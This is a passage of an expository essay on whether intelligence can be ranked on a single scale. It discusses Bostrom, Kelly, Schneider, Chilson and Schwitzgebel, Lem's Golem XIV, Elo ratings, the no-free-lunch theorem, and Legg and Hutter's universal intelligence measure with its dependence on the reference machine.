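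The disagreement makes less practical difference than one might expect. If scientists had studied the cube from the Moon for a century without success and a company wanted to melt it down, a realist would hesitate because there might be someone inside. Shanahan would also have grounds to hesitate, because a century of failure doesn't show that an encounter is impossible.

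## Whether minds can be ranked from a neutral standpoint

Suppose scientists have recognised an unfamiliar mind and want to know how its intelligence compares with a human's. They could give it human tests, but a poor result might mean only that the tests don't measure the abilities it has. They need a neutral standpoint, a position for comparing minds that does not depend on how any particular mind is organised. Some writers assume that minds have a rough order which anyone could see from such a standpoint. Others think that every order reflects somebody's choice of what to count.

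### The linear model

Much writing about the future of AI assumes the linear model of intelligence, as the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel show in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Their main examples are the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2005 Kurzweil used the term "narrow AI" for programs that do one useful job, such as playing chess, at least as well as a person. He expected such programs to cover more subjects and become more flexible as engineers combined methods. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom placed the best AI of the day "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He described a machine that first matches one human, then matches all of humanity combined, and finally far surpasses it.

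Bostrom knew that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators beat us at arithmetic. He still ranked them below us, because each does one thing well and we do many things. His scale therefore has to combine breadth with performance, and it is only as good as the method of combining them. He also distinguished three kinds of superior mind, as Karolina Owczarek (2019) explains in *Rozum wyzwolony*: machines that think as we do but faster, networks of machines that achieve more together, and machines whose thinking is better in quality.

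Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially depend on the linear model, because a graph of growth needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. Anyone who claims exponential growth also has to defend the units of measurement, not just the ranking. If a machine scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, its score doubles each year. If the same four levels are relabelled 1, 2, 3 and 4, their order is unchanged, but the score rises by one point a year.

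The idea of superintelligence depends much less on a linear model of intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is similar, and requires a mind to greatly exceed humans "in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that beat every person at every task would rank above them however anyone weighted the tasks. The linear model matters most before that point, when a machine is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and somebody wants to say whether it has reached the human level.

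### Kelly's many dimensions

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) compares Bostrom's scale to a scale of loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end. He invites anyone who believes in it to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. He knows of no evidence for any such ranking. He thinks each mind is a mixture of many abilities that vary separately. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but some of its other abilities are weaker than ours.

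Kelly also appeals to evolution. Biologists no longer picture a ladder with humans at the top, since every living species has an equally long line of ancestors. He infers that there is no ladder of intelligence either. This inference is weak, because species that have been evolving for the same length of time, such as bacteria and humans, can still differ in how many problems they can solve.

Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, but this doesn't follow from his view that intelligence has many dimensions. Athletics has many events too, but if one decathlete beats another in all ten, we can tell who is the better all-rounder without a points table. Kelly could reply that no mind will ever beat us at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose device never outperforms specialised ones. But a machine wouldn't have to outperform specialised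 devices to surpass humans in every ability. It could still lose to a calculator at sums, as humans do. Trade-offs also apply mainly to designs made with the same resources. A recent phone takes sharper pictures, stores more and calculates faster than one from twenty years ago, because its makers had better components.

### Schneider's savant systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop, uses the term "savant systems" for machines that beat humans at some things and do much worse at others. Chatbots are her main example. They have a much wider range than a chess program and already surpass people in several ways, but they have struggled with tasks most adults find basic, such as counting.

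Schneider contrasts these systems with what she calls strict artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary mental tasks. A chatbot could meet that standard only if its makers fixed its weaknesses and "dumbed down" its strengths. She warns that machines may surpass us without first becoming just like us, contrary to what some people expect.

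This warning holds even if the linear model is true. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the situation to climbing a mountain. Every hiker who reaches the top has passed the three-quarter mark, but not all by the same path. Similarly, a machine could pass through an overall human level with a pattern of abilities that no human has ever had. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the linear model's assumption that this mountain has a definite summit or a three-quarter mark.

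Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the word "savant" has an unfortunate history. Many autistic people object to it because others have stereotyped them as having one amazing gift and a general disability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to say that people differ in their patterns of skill, and that a pattern can be unusual without being a defect.

### Why no weights are natural

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goal in more kinds of environment. To measure intelligence as a single number, a researcher would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each matters, measure performance on all of them and choose a formula for combining the results. The formula might, for example, give a low total to any mind that fails completely at something important.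 Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that some other list and formula would always be about as plausible and give a very different answer.

We can't use human performance to decide which list is right. People do badly in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust and in the middle of the sky. We can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Judging a language model by leaving its computer in a desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how we perform in the sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure, but they object to treating the tasks and places that humans favour as the standard for every mind.

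They also doubt that general intelligence is a single thing that a better test could measure. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this ability should be grouped with solving word puzzles. IQ scores may correlate with a wider set of abilities in humans, but that correlation may not hold in machines, so a machine's high score doesn't show that it has those other abilities.

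This part of their case depends on evidence about whether abilities rise and fall together in every kind of mind. If they did, a single number would capture most of the information, and the choice of weights used to calculate it would hardly matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the correlations to be weak across species and machines. Testing this for AI systems requires measuring how uneven their scores are.

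The argument about weights is stronger, but a single-number score can still be useful. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they measure the cost of living, because the result depends on which goods they put in the basket. A family that spends half its income on rent needs a different basket from one that owns its house, and neither basket is the natural one. Each family can still learn whether its own costs have risen. Likewise, an employer who needs a translator can weigh abilities by what the job requires. Those weights are not arbitrary, but the resulting score measures only suitability for that job.

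### A worked example

Suppose three minds take two tests, one of memory for places and one of following instructions. Mind A scores 9 and 2, B scores 5 and 5, and C scores 4 and 4. One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. B dominates C, so anyone who adds up the scores must rank B above C, whichever test they think matters more.

The ranking of A and B depends on the weights. Let *w* be memory's share of the total weight, so that following instructions gets 1 − *w*. A's total is 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*, and B's is always 5. A therefore beats B only if memory carries more than 3/7 of the weight. By the same reasoning, A beats C only if memory carries more than 2/7.

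| Weight on memory | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.4 | 5 | 4 | B, C, A |
| 0.35 | 4.45 | 5 | 4 | B, A, C |
| 0.60 | 6.2 | 5 | 4 | A, B, C |

A can rank first, second or last depending on how the scores are weighted, even when everyone agrees on the scores. So some comparisons need no neutral standpoint, but others have no answer until someone chooses the weights. Even a judge with perfect knowledge of all three minds would have to choose weights before saying whether A is more intelligent than B.

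The weights don't always have to be exact. If one judge gives memory half the weight and another gives it nine-tenths, they disagree about its importance but both put A first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that precise weights would be arbitrary, but a ranking can still be secure if all defensible weights lead to it.

The ranking also depends on choices other than the weights. A judge who rates each mind by its worst ability would give A 2, B 5 and C 4, and would put A last without using any weights. B would still beat C, even if the testers stretched or squeezed the marks on either test, as long as they kept them in the same order.

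Dominance is the safest kind of ranking, but it becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If a coin toss decided which of two minds did better on each task, with no ties, one would dominate the other half the time on two tasks, but only once in 512 times on ten. A mathematical proof shows that no mind dominates another across all computable environments. Real abilities are often related, so dominance should be more common than the coin-toss figures suggest. Even so, a single new task on which the dominated mind did better would end the dominance.

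### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing the scale with a comparison openly centred on humans. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, and strange to the degree that it differs. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mental processes. Neither "familiar" nor "strange" refers to a level of intelligence. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but this alone doesn't make the dog more intelligent.

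Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI the strangest intelligence that people have met so far. An octopus, like us, at least has a body and an evolved nervous system, and it looks for food and mates. But they also distinguish inward from outward strangeness. A chatbot may be much stranger than an octopus inwardly and much more familiar outwardly, since it can discuss a novel with us.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the idea to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a machine. Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, will badly mislabel it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered images that people can't see. Some critics take the mistakes as proof that the program never learned what the picture shows, but Chilson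 and Schwitzgebel infer from this finding that the programs are reasoning sensibly in an alien way. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone and which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

The experiment shows only that the errors have a pattern, which a program can follow consistently without understanding anything. The comparison with illusions is still a good reason not to judge a whole mind by one absurd mistake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that critics who do so are assuming the linear model, but one mistake would be weak evidence even on a single scale, since chess champions sometimes leave a queen undefended. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also caution that an excellent result on one kind of test doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities.

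The errors of a strange intelligence are harder to predict. A teacher who sees a pupil solve difficult equations can usually assume that the pupil can count, because in people the first skill depends on the second. If a strange intelligence solved the same equations, the teacher would have to check whether it could count.

### Lem's levels of intelligence

Stanisław Lem imagined how a mind more intelligent than ours might rank minds. In *Golem XIV*, which appears in English in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, the American military builds a series of increasingly powerful computers to plan its wars. Golem, the last of the series, announces that it has no interest in military supremacy. A still more powerful machine called Honest Annie stops answering questions. The Pentagon lends both to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Golem lectures to invited guests.

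In a lecture about itself, Golem begins with what looks like the linear model. It sets the human brain at zero, gives animals negative values and asks the audience to imagine a brain swelling like a balloon, to an IQ of two hundred, three hundred and beyond. The brain then disappears into a "zone of silence", where it is too large to work in its old way but can't yet work in a new one. If it gets through, it comes out stronger, but there are more zones above. Golem places itself above the first zone and Honest Annie above the second.

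Golem then argues that minds exist at different levels but do not form a single line. An intelligence that has passed through a zone differs in kind from those below. There is more than one way through each zone, so the routes branch like the tree of evolution. Some branches lead higher and others are dead ends, and no mind can tell beforehand which kind it has entered. Golem believes that an earlier machine in its series took the other route through the first zone, climbed higher than Golem and then got stuck. It also expects a division between minds at much higher levels, as deep as the one between plants and animals.

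Golem says the tasks that measure a brain's growth are "solvable only from the top down", because each step up requires means that a mind has only after taking it. This remark is about a mind trying to raise itself, so it doesn't show that an outsider could never tell which of two minds stood higher. The fictional scientist who introduces the lectures is more cautious than Golem. Some of his colleagues think humans, Golem and Annie form three ascending levels of intellect, but he says he has reached no firm judgement.

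In a comment on his official website, Lem.pl, Lem calls the book a magnifying projector for views that are generally his own. His examples concern evolution, genes and the separation of intelligence from personality, so they don't show that he believed in Golem's levels.

In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem (1964) says that other forms of intelligence are not "more stupid" or "cleverer" than the human form. He defines intelligence as a regulator that copes with disturbances in its surroundings by using knowledge acquired over its history. Humans cope mainly by changing their surroundings. On a planet with much more violent disturbances, he suggests, intelligent creatures might deliberately redesign their own bodies instead. People might refuse to call this intelligent, just as someone who thinks all trees are conifers would find no trees in an oak wood. Lem presents the idea as his personal opinion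 and admits that no facts support it.

These two positions are compatible. Minds could differ in level, and two minds at the same level could still differ in ways that make neither cleverer. To use Lem's definition as a common measure, by ranking minds on how large a disturbance they can cope with, someone would have to decide how to compare different kinds of disturbance. For example, one species might survive an ice age and die out in an epidemic, while another did the reverse.

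### Rankings made from the inside

A stronger claim is that any judge can rank minds only from the standpoint of its own makeup. A judge has to notice certain abilities and care about certain results, and what a human, a dolphin or a machine notices and cares about depends on that makeup. It may therefore seem that no ranking is objective.

The first part of this claim is plausible. Even Golem looks down on humanity from a particular standpoint and uses the human brain as its zero point. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because whether something meets a standard is a separate question from where the standard came from. People once measured length in feet and hands, which are parts of their own bodies, but a ten-foot wall is still higher than an eight-foot wall for a spider.

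A defender of the claim can answer that height is a single quantity, whereas the tasks in a ranking of minds are a selection. This reply is fair and shows what the claim gets right. "B is more intelligent than C" doesn't specify which tasks count, but "B beats C on both of these tests" is complete, as is "A beats B if memory carries more than 3/7 of the weight". Even a dolphin that saw no value in either test could accept these last two statements. But no judge can give a reason, from a neutral standpoint, for everyone to care about these two tests.

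Prediction might offer a test of intelligence that no mind could dismiss as foreign, but it can mislead or fail to produce a ranking. In Lem's story, Golem can predict what a person will say well in advance, and people can't do the same to Golem. Golem also says that a higher intelligence may contain the picture of the world that a lower one has formed. If one mind can model another but the second can't model the first, it seems natural to rank the first higher, and both sides could check the result by opening sealed predictions. However, being hard to predict is no sign of intelligence, since nobody can predict a fair coin. Two very different minds might also each fail to predict the other, in which case the test wouldn't rank them.

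### Ranking greater minds by their results

Golem ranks Honest Annie above itself although it can't follow her thoughts. Part of its evidence is that she keeps working without outside electricity, which the human engineers already know but can't explain. Perhaps, then, a lesser mind can rank greater ones by their results.

Someone who sets an examination usually can't keep ranking minds that surpass their own. If two pupils know far more than their teacher, both may get full marks, and the teacher will not learn which is better. A contest avoids this problem because the contestants challenge each other, and the judge only has to recognise who has won.

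Chess is the best example. Players use a rating system named after the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player leads by *D* points, the usual formula for that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With equal ratings the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. With a lead of 400 points the formula becomes 1 / (1 + 1/10), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99.

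After each game, the organisers multiply the difference between the player's actual and expected scores by a fixed number and add the result to the player's rating. If that number is 20, a player with a 400-point lead gains about 2 points for winning but loses about 18 for losing. A player whose rating is too high will score less than the formula predicts, so over many games the rating will tend to fall until the predictions fit.

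The organisers do not need to be good at chess to use this procedure. They need to know the legal moves, recognise checkmate and do some arithmetic. People can therefore rank chess engines whose moves no grandmaster fully understands. They can also compare an engine with players it never meets, if games against players of intermediate strength link them.

The ratings are less informative than their precision suggests. Only the differences between them matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, and an engine rated 3,200 is not twice as good at chess as a person rated 1,600. The formula predicts that the engine would score about 0.9999 points per game against that person, but this prediction relies on a chain of results among players rated between them, because nobody will play enough games to test it directly.

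The game also has to be difficult enough to distinguish between players. Careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so that game can't separate a sensible child from the most powerful computer. A rating also measures skill only in the game it comes from, so someone who wants to combine chess with translation and medical diagnosis has to choose weights again.

The minds being compared must also share a goal. Golem's builders wanted a military strategist, and by that standard Golem was a failure and Honest Annie a worse one. A table of results would have put both below an ordinary general. The judges would have measured performance correctly, but they would have mistaken the machines' refusal to do the work for a lack of ability.

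Results are most useful for judging minds when success is easier to recognise than to achieve. Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can be extremely hard, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. Advice about how to govern a country over the next century is harder to check. If two greater minds gave opposite advice, a lesser mind could follow only one of them and might not live to see whether that advice was right.

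Even a fair contest with an agreed goal may not produce a ranking. Suppose that A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, with the usual winner averaging a score of 0.75 per game. Their Elo ratings then depend on how often each pair plays. If all three pairs play equally often, the ratings are equal, and the Elo formula wrongly predicts an even match between every pair. If A and C never meet, A is rated about 191 rating points above B, and B the same distance above C. The formula then predicts that A would average 0.9 against C, when A would actually average 0.25.

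Three dice can beat one another in a cycle. Suppose the first has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five throws out of nine on average. If minds beat one another in the same pattern, even a perfectly neutral judge who knew which mind beats which could not rank them.

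## What mathematics shows about measuring intelligence

Most rankings of minds depend on the choice of tasks and the weight given to each. Mathematicians have tried to avoid favouring particular tasks by considering all possible minds, all possible problems, or all environments that a computer could simulate. They can prove exact results about these collections, but they still have to choose weights, and that choice matters a great deal.

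### Counting possible minds

Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many possible minds, assuming that every mind is a program. A computer stores a program as a string of noughts and ones, which is also a whole number in binary, so each mind has its own number. Suppose a mind's favourite number is 7. If an engineer copies the mind and changes the favourite to 8, the copy counts as a new mind because it contains different information. The engineer can repeat this with 9, 10 and so on without end. Yampolskiy gets the same result by adding a delay after each step a mind takes, of one nanosecond in one version, two in the next, and so on.

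Each mind corresponds to a whole number, so the infinity of minds is countable, meaning that a single list could include them all. To make the list, someone would go through the whole numbers and keep those that encode a mind. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any program that could make this check correctly in every case, so the list exists only in principle. Even a very small difference makes a mind distinct under this argument. A woman who changes her favourite colour becomes a different mind, so an infinity of minds need not contain much variety.

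In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) go further and infer that most possible minds are more intelligent than ours. They treat possible minds as the possible algorithms for thinking, and base their inference on the limited number of these that human minds can perform.

Whether the majority of an infinite set has some property can depend on the order in which its members are listed. In the usual order, one whole number in ten is a multiple of ten. If the numbers are listed as 10, 20, 1, 30, 40, 2, 50, 60, 3 and so on, every number still appears exactly once, but two in every three are multiples of ten. The same can happen with minds. Suppose one mind is duller than a human and another is brighter, and each has infinitely many copies with different favourite numbers. These minds could be listed with nine dull ones for every bright one, or the reverse.

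Probability can't be divided equally among infinitely many minds. If each mind had the same positive probability, however small, the total would be infinite, and if each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero. Legg and Hutter (2007) face the same problem in *Universal Intelligence* when they try to average over infinitely many environments, and they conclude that some must get more weight than others. To say what "most minds" are like, Ziesche and Yampolskiy would need a measure, a rule that divides a total of 1 among the minds, but they don't give one.

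The answer depends on the measure. If each extra binary digit in a program halves its share of the total, minds much simpler than ours could easily make up most of that total. If we instead count all the programs up to some length and let that length grow, nearly all of them end up longer than any particular human mind's program, because the number of possible strings doubles with each extra digit. This is probably the best case for Ziesche and Yampolskiy, but a longer program isn't always more intelligent, since it may just contain a long list of arbitrary numbers.

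Yampolskiy also uses counting to argue that humans could never fully understand some minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some minds have far more, so a human can't have a different state for each of theirs. This would prevent full understanding if understanding something required a separate state for each of its states. But a child who sees how one dial turns the next can understand how a mechanical counter works, even if the counter has enough dials to have more states than a brain.

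### No free lunch

"Most" has a clear meaning in a finite collection, where every member can be given equal weight. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) recommends defining AI with only finite sets, which he thinks are adequate for a finite universe, to avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets. But equal weights cause a different problem, because David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem (1997) implies that all search methods do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem of a given kind.

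The smallest interesting case has two boxes, each containing either a prize (1) or nothing (0), so there are four possible arrangements. One searcher always opens the left box first, and another the right. Each stops when it finds a prize.

| Left box | Right box | Left-first searcher finds a prize | Right-first searcher finds a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | never |
| 0 | 1 | in the second box opened | in the first box opened |
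| 1 | 0 | in the first box opened | in the second box opened |
| 1 | 1 | in the first box opened | in the first box opened |

Each searcher succeeds on the first attempt in two arrangements, succeeds on the second in one, and fails in one. They tie because the arrangements are weighted equally. If the arrangement with a prize only on the left has a probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each, the left-first searcher succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.6 and the right-first searcher with probability 0.4.

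With more boxes, a searcher can use what it has found to decide where to look next, but on average this doesn't help either. Whatever the opened boxes contained, exactly half of the remaining possible arrangements have a prize in any given unopened box. A rule such as "look next to the last prize" does well when prizes are clustered and badly when they are spread out, and the gains and losses cancel over all the arrangements.

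The theorem doesn't imply that a worm is as intelligent as a person, because almost all of the arrangements it averages over have no pattern. With 100 boxes, fewer than one arrangement in a million has a description more than 20 binary digits shorter than a plain list of the contents. Real prizes, such as berries and lost keys, are rarely scattered without a pattern. The theorem does show that anyone who calls one searcher better than another is assuming that some problems are more common or more important than others.

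### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun had already objected to the term "artificial general intelligence" because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized", in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. In the December exchange, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

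Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. He still called brains "extremely general", and argued that a system's generality depends on what it can do in theory, as a Turing machine's does. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Some, called universal Turing machines, can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and tape.

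A counting argument gives LeCun some support. A creature that receives ten yes-or-no signals can face 1,024 combinations of them. If it answers yes or no to each combination, it could follow any of 2^1024 possible rules, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. With a hundred signals, storing an arbitrary rule would take 2^100 separate answers, more than any brain can hold. So a brain can master only a tiny share of the possible rules.

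However, neither standard is much use for comparing minds. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would be universal in Hassabis's sense, but nobody thought such computers were generally intelligent. Every finite system is specialised in LeCun's sense. Unless someone specifies which tasks count, a person and a chess program are either both universal or both specialised, even though only the person can learn chess, French and plumbing.

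### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure the intelligence of humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots with a single measure that did not favour any of them. They first defined intelligence in words, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can convey a goal to an agent that does not understand language, such as a dog that gets a biscuit when it does the right thing.

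One example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head wins half the time and averages 50 cents a round, while one who always guesses two heads averages 25 cents. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter consider every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the rewards in it never add up to more than 1. An agent's universal intelligence is

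Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over all the environments.

*K* measures complexity. A string of a trillion zeros is long, but a short program can print it, so its *K* is low. A trillion coin tosses almost always have a high *K*, because no program much shorter than the full list can reproduce them. Each extra bit of *K* halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a *K* of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a *K* of 20 has a weight of about one in a million.

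Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5. People who answer 10 prefer the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter's weighting tends to give higher scores to agents that do the same.

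Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent gains more from doing fairly well in many simple environments than from excelling in a complicated one. They expect Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, to score very low because it can only play chess. They rank it below a simple learner that records which action has usually paid best after each observation. That learner would miss the pattern in an environment that rewards never repeating the last action, so a version with a longer memory ranks higher. A version that also plans ahead ranks higher still, because it will climb a playground slide to ride down.

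AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate *K* in every case. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

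### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter define *K* using a universal computer that they call the reference machine. Choosing this machine is a little like choosing a language to describe things in. In English, one word is enough to refer to chess, but in a language without that word, a speaker would have to explain the rules.

Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it has a translator, a program that imitates the other machine. Changing the reference machine therefore raises the *K* of any string by at most the length of the translator. A 100-bit translator hardly matters when the shortest program for a string is a million bits long.

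A difference of 100 bits in *K* matters much more in a sum of weights, because it changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, more than a million trillion trillion. The simplest environments carry the most weight, and 100 bits is a large difference for them.

Suppose two environments have *K* values of 5 and 8 on one machine, and 8 and 5 on a second. An agent that earns the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the other gets 1/32 from the pair on the first machine and 1/256 on the second. An agent with the opposite strengths gets 1/256 on the first machine and 1/32 on the second, so which agent ranks higher depends on the machine.

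Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple. They also claim as a merit of their measure that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". This is hard to reconcile with the effect of changing the machine, unless there is a basis other than preference for choosing one.

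### Leike and Hutter's results

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which Marcus Hutter later wrote with Jan Leike (2015), helps to show how serious the problem is. It scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then describes an environment in which only the first action matters. An agent that begins with action α gets the full reward for ever, and one that begins with β never gets any.

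They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and divide the remaining 0.001 among all computable environments in the usual way. Every environment still has some weight, so this counts as a universal weighting. Any agent that begins with α scores more than 0.999, and any agent that begins with β scores less than 0.001. An agent that chooses α and then does nothing will therefore beat one that chooses β and then solves every other problem. Swapping the results of the two actions would move the agents that choose α from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

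Leike and Hutter get more general results from a weighting they call dogmatic. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. For any policy that a computer could follow, they give a large weight to an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent departs from the policy even once, it never gets another reward.

An AIXI that starts with this weighting will follow the policy unless it expects the policy to earn almost nothing. It can't learn that the threat is empty without disobeying. If the policy is to predict a series of bits and it gets only every third one right, AIXI will do the same, even though it could get about half right by tossing a coin.

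It follows that the best agent under one reference machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score under another, and that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as any policy can under some reference machine.

For agents with a fixed lifespan, Leike and Hutter also construct a machine under which every policy gets the same score. The machine scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way, weighting each equally, before it computes their effects. The agent's choices then make no difference on average, much as in the search with boxes.

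They also prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, where dominating means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, behave identically up to some point and then choose different actions. A programmer can write an environment that reproduces everything up to that point, then rewards Ann's choice forever and gives nothing for any other. Bob does worse there, so he doesn't dominate Ann. An environment that rewards Bob's choice instead shows that Ann doesn't dominate Bob. The program only has to store a short history and one action, so it works even if no computer could imitate Ann.

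These environments are poor tests of intelligence because they reward an arbitrary choice, so a tester might reasonably leave them out. But the tester would need a reason that doesn't come only from knowing which agent should win. Leaving out complicated environments wouldn't be enough, because Leike and Hutter's examples can be very simple. The theorem doesn't affect comparisons on a limited list of tasks, where one agent may well dominate another.

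Much of the trouble comes from mistakes the agent can never undo. Leike and Hutter note an exception for a class of environments in which the agent can always get back from one situation to another. An agent like AIXI will eventually do as well as possible in these environments, even if it starts with a bad weighting, provided it looks further and further ahead as it gets older. This result covers only eventual performance and doesn't rank agents by how quickly they learn. Real environments also allow mistakes that can't be undone, such as walking off a cliff or eating a poisonous mushroom.

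### Looking for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their reference machines are unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose a machine that rewards doing nothing. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without relying on somebody's taste.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a way to weight universal machines that did not depend on anyone's choice, an attempt Leike and Hutter call remarkable but unsuccessful. He considered how likely one machine is to imitate another, treating imitation as easier when it needs only a short translator. These likelihoods describe an endless walk from machine to machine that takes the easier steps more often. If the walk preserved a fixed set of proportions among the machines, those proportions would give each machine its weight. Müller proved that no such proportions exist.

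Another idea is to accept a machine only if the translators between it and some ordinary machine are short in both directions. Leike and Hutter object that someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine. Their figures suggest that the rule would also let in some very bad machines. For example, a machine could make an agent so dogmatic that it abandons a favoured policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Imitating the ordinary machine on this dogmatic one takes only about ten extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, but that description is short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing".

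People could still agree on a reference machine, as they agreed on the metre. But switching machines may change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

### Legg and Veness's test

The contrived machines would matter less if ordinary ones nearly always produced the same order. Legg and Veness (2011) made a first practical test of this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, to which they added one for random events. They generated programs at random and used each one as an environment. This method produces short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments got more weight. They ran each program once with its rewards unchanged and once with them reversed, so that an agent acting at random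 would average zero.

Legg and Veness tested several learning programs, most of them in 10,000 randomly chosen environments. After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the programs ranked in the order they had expected. The random agent came last. Next came a program that tracks the average reward for each action and ignores everything else it observes. Three versions of Q-learning did better. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward each action is likely to lead to in each situation, and corrects the table as it goes. MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI and builds a more complex model of its surroundings, scored highest. It also learned more slowly, and its rank changed in shorter trials.

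The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or reversed the order of observations and rewards. They admit that one reference machine is only one data point, but find it somewhat encouraging that it was the only one they tried.

This is good evidence that a simple machine can give sensible results, but the agents were easy to rank because they were all general-purpose learners and some were refinements of others. Reference machines are more likely to disagree about agents with opposite strengths, such as the earlier pair of minds, one with a good memory for places and the other better at following instructions.

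Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of machine might favour some agents. A language designed for lists would give more weight to environments made of lists, and one designed for logic would favour logical puzzles. If the machine has to be complex, they would choose one that resembles the real world, so that common challenges carry more weight. Such a test would be very useful for judging a household robot, but it would not be neutral, because a machine that resembled the seabed would produce a different test.

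### Environments as voters

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares agents by treating environments as voters instead of adding up the agents' rewards. Each environment votes for whichever agent earned more reward in it, regardless of the margin. Alexander defends ignoring the margin by pointing out that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 would leave the environment otherwise unchanged.

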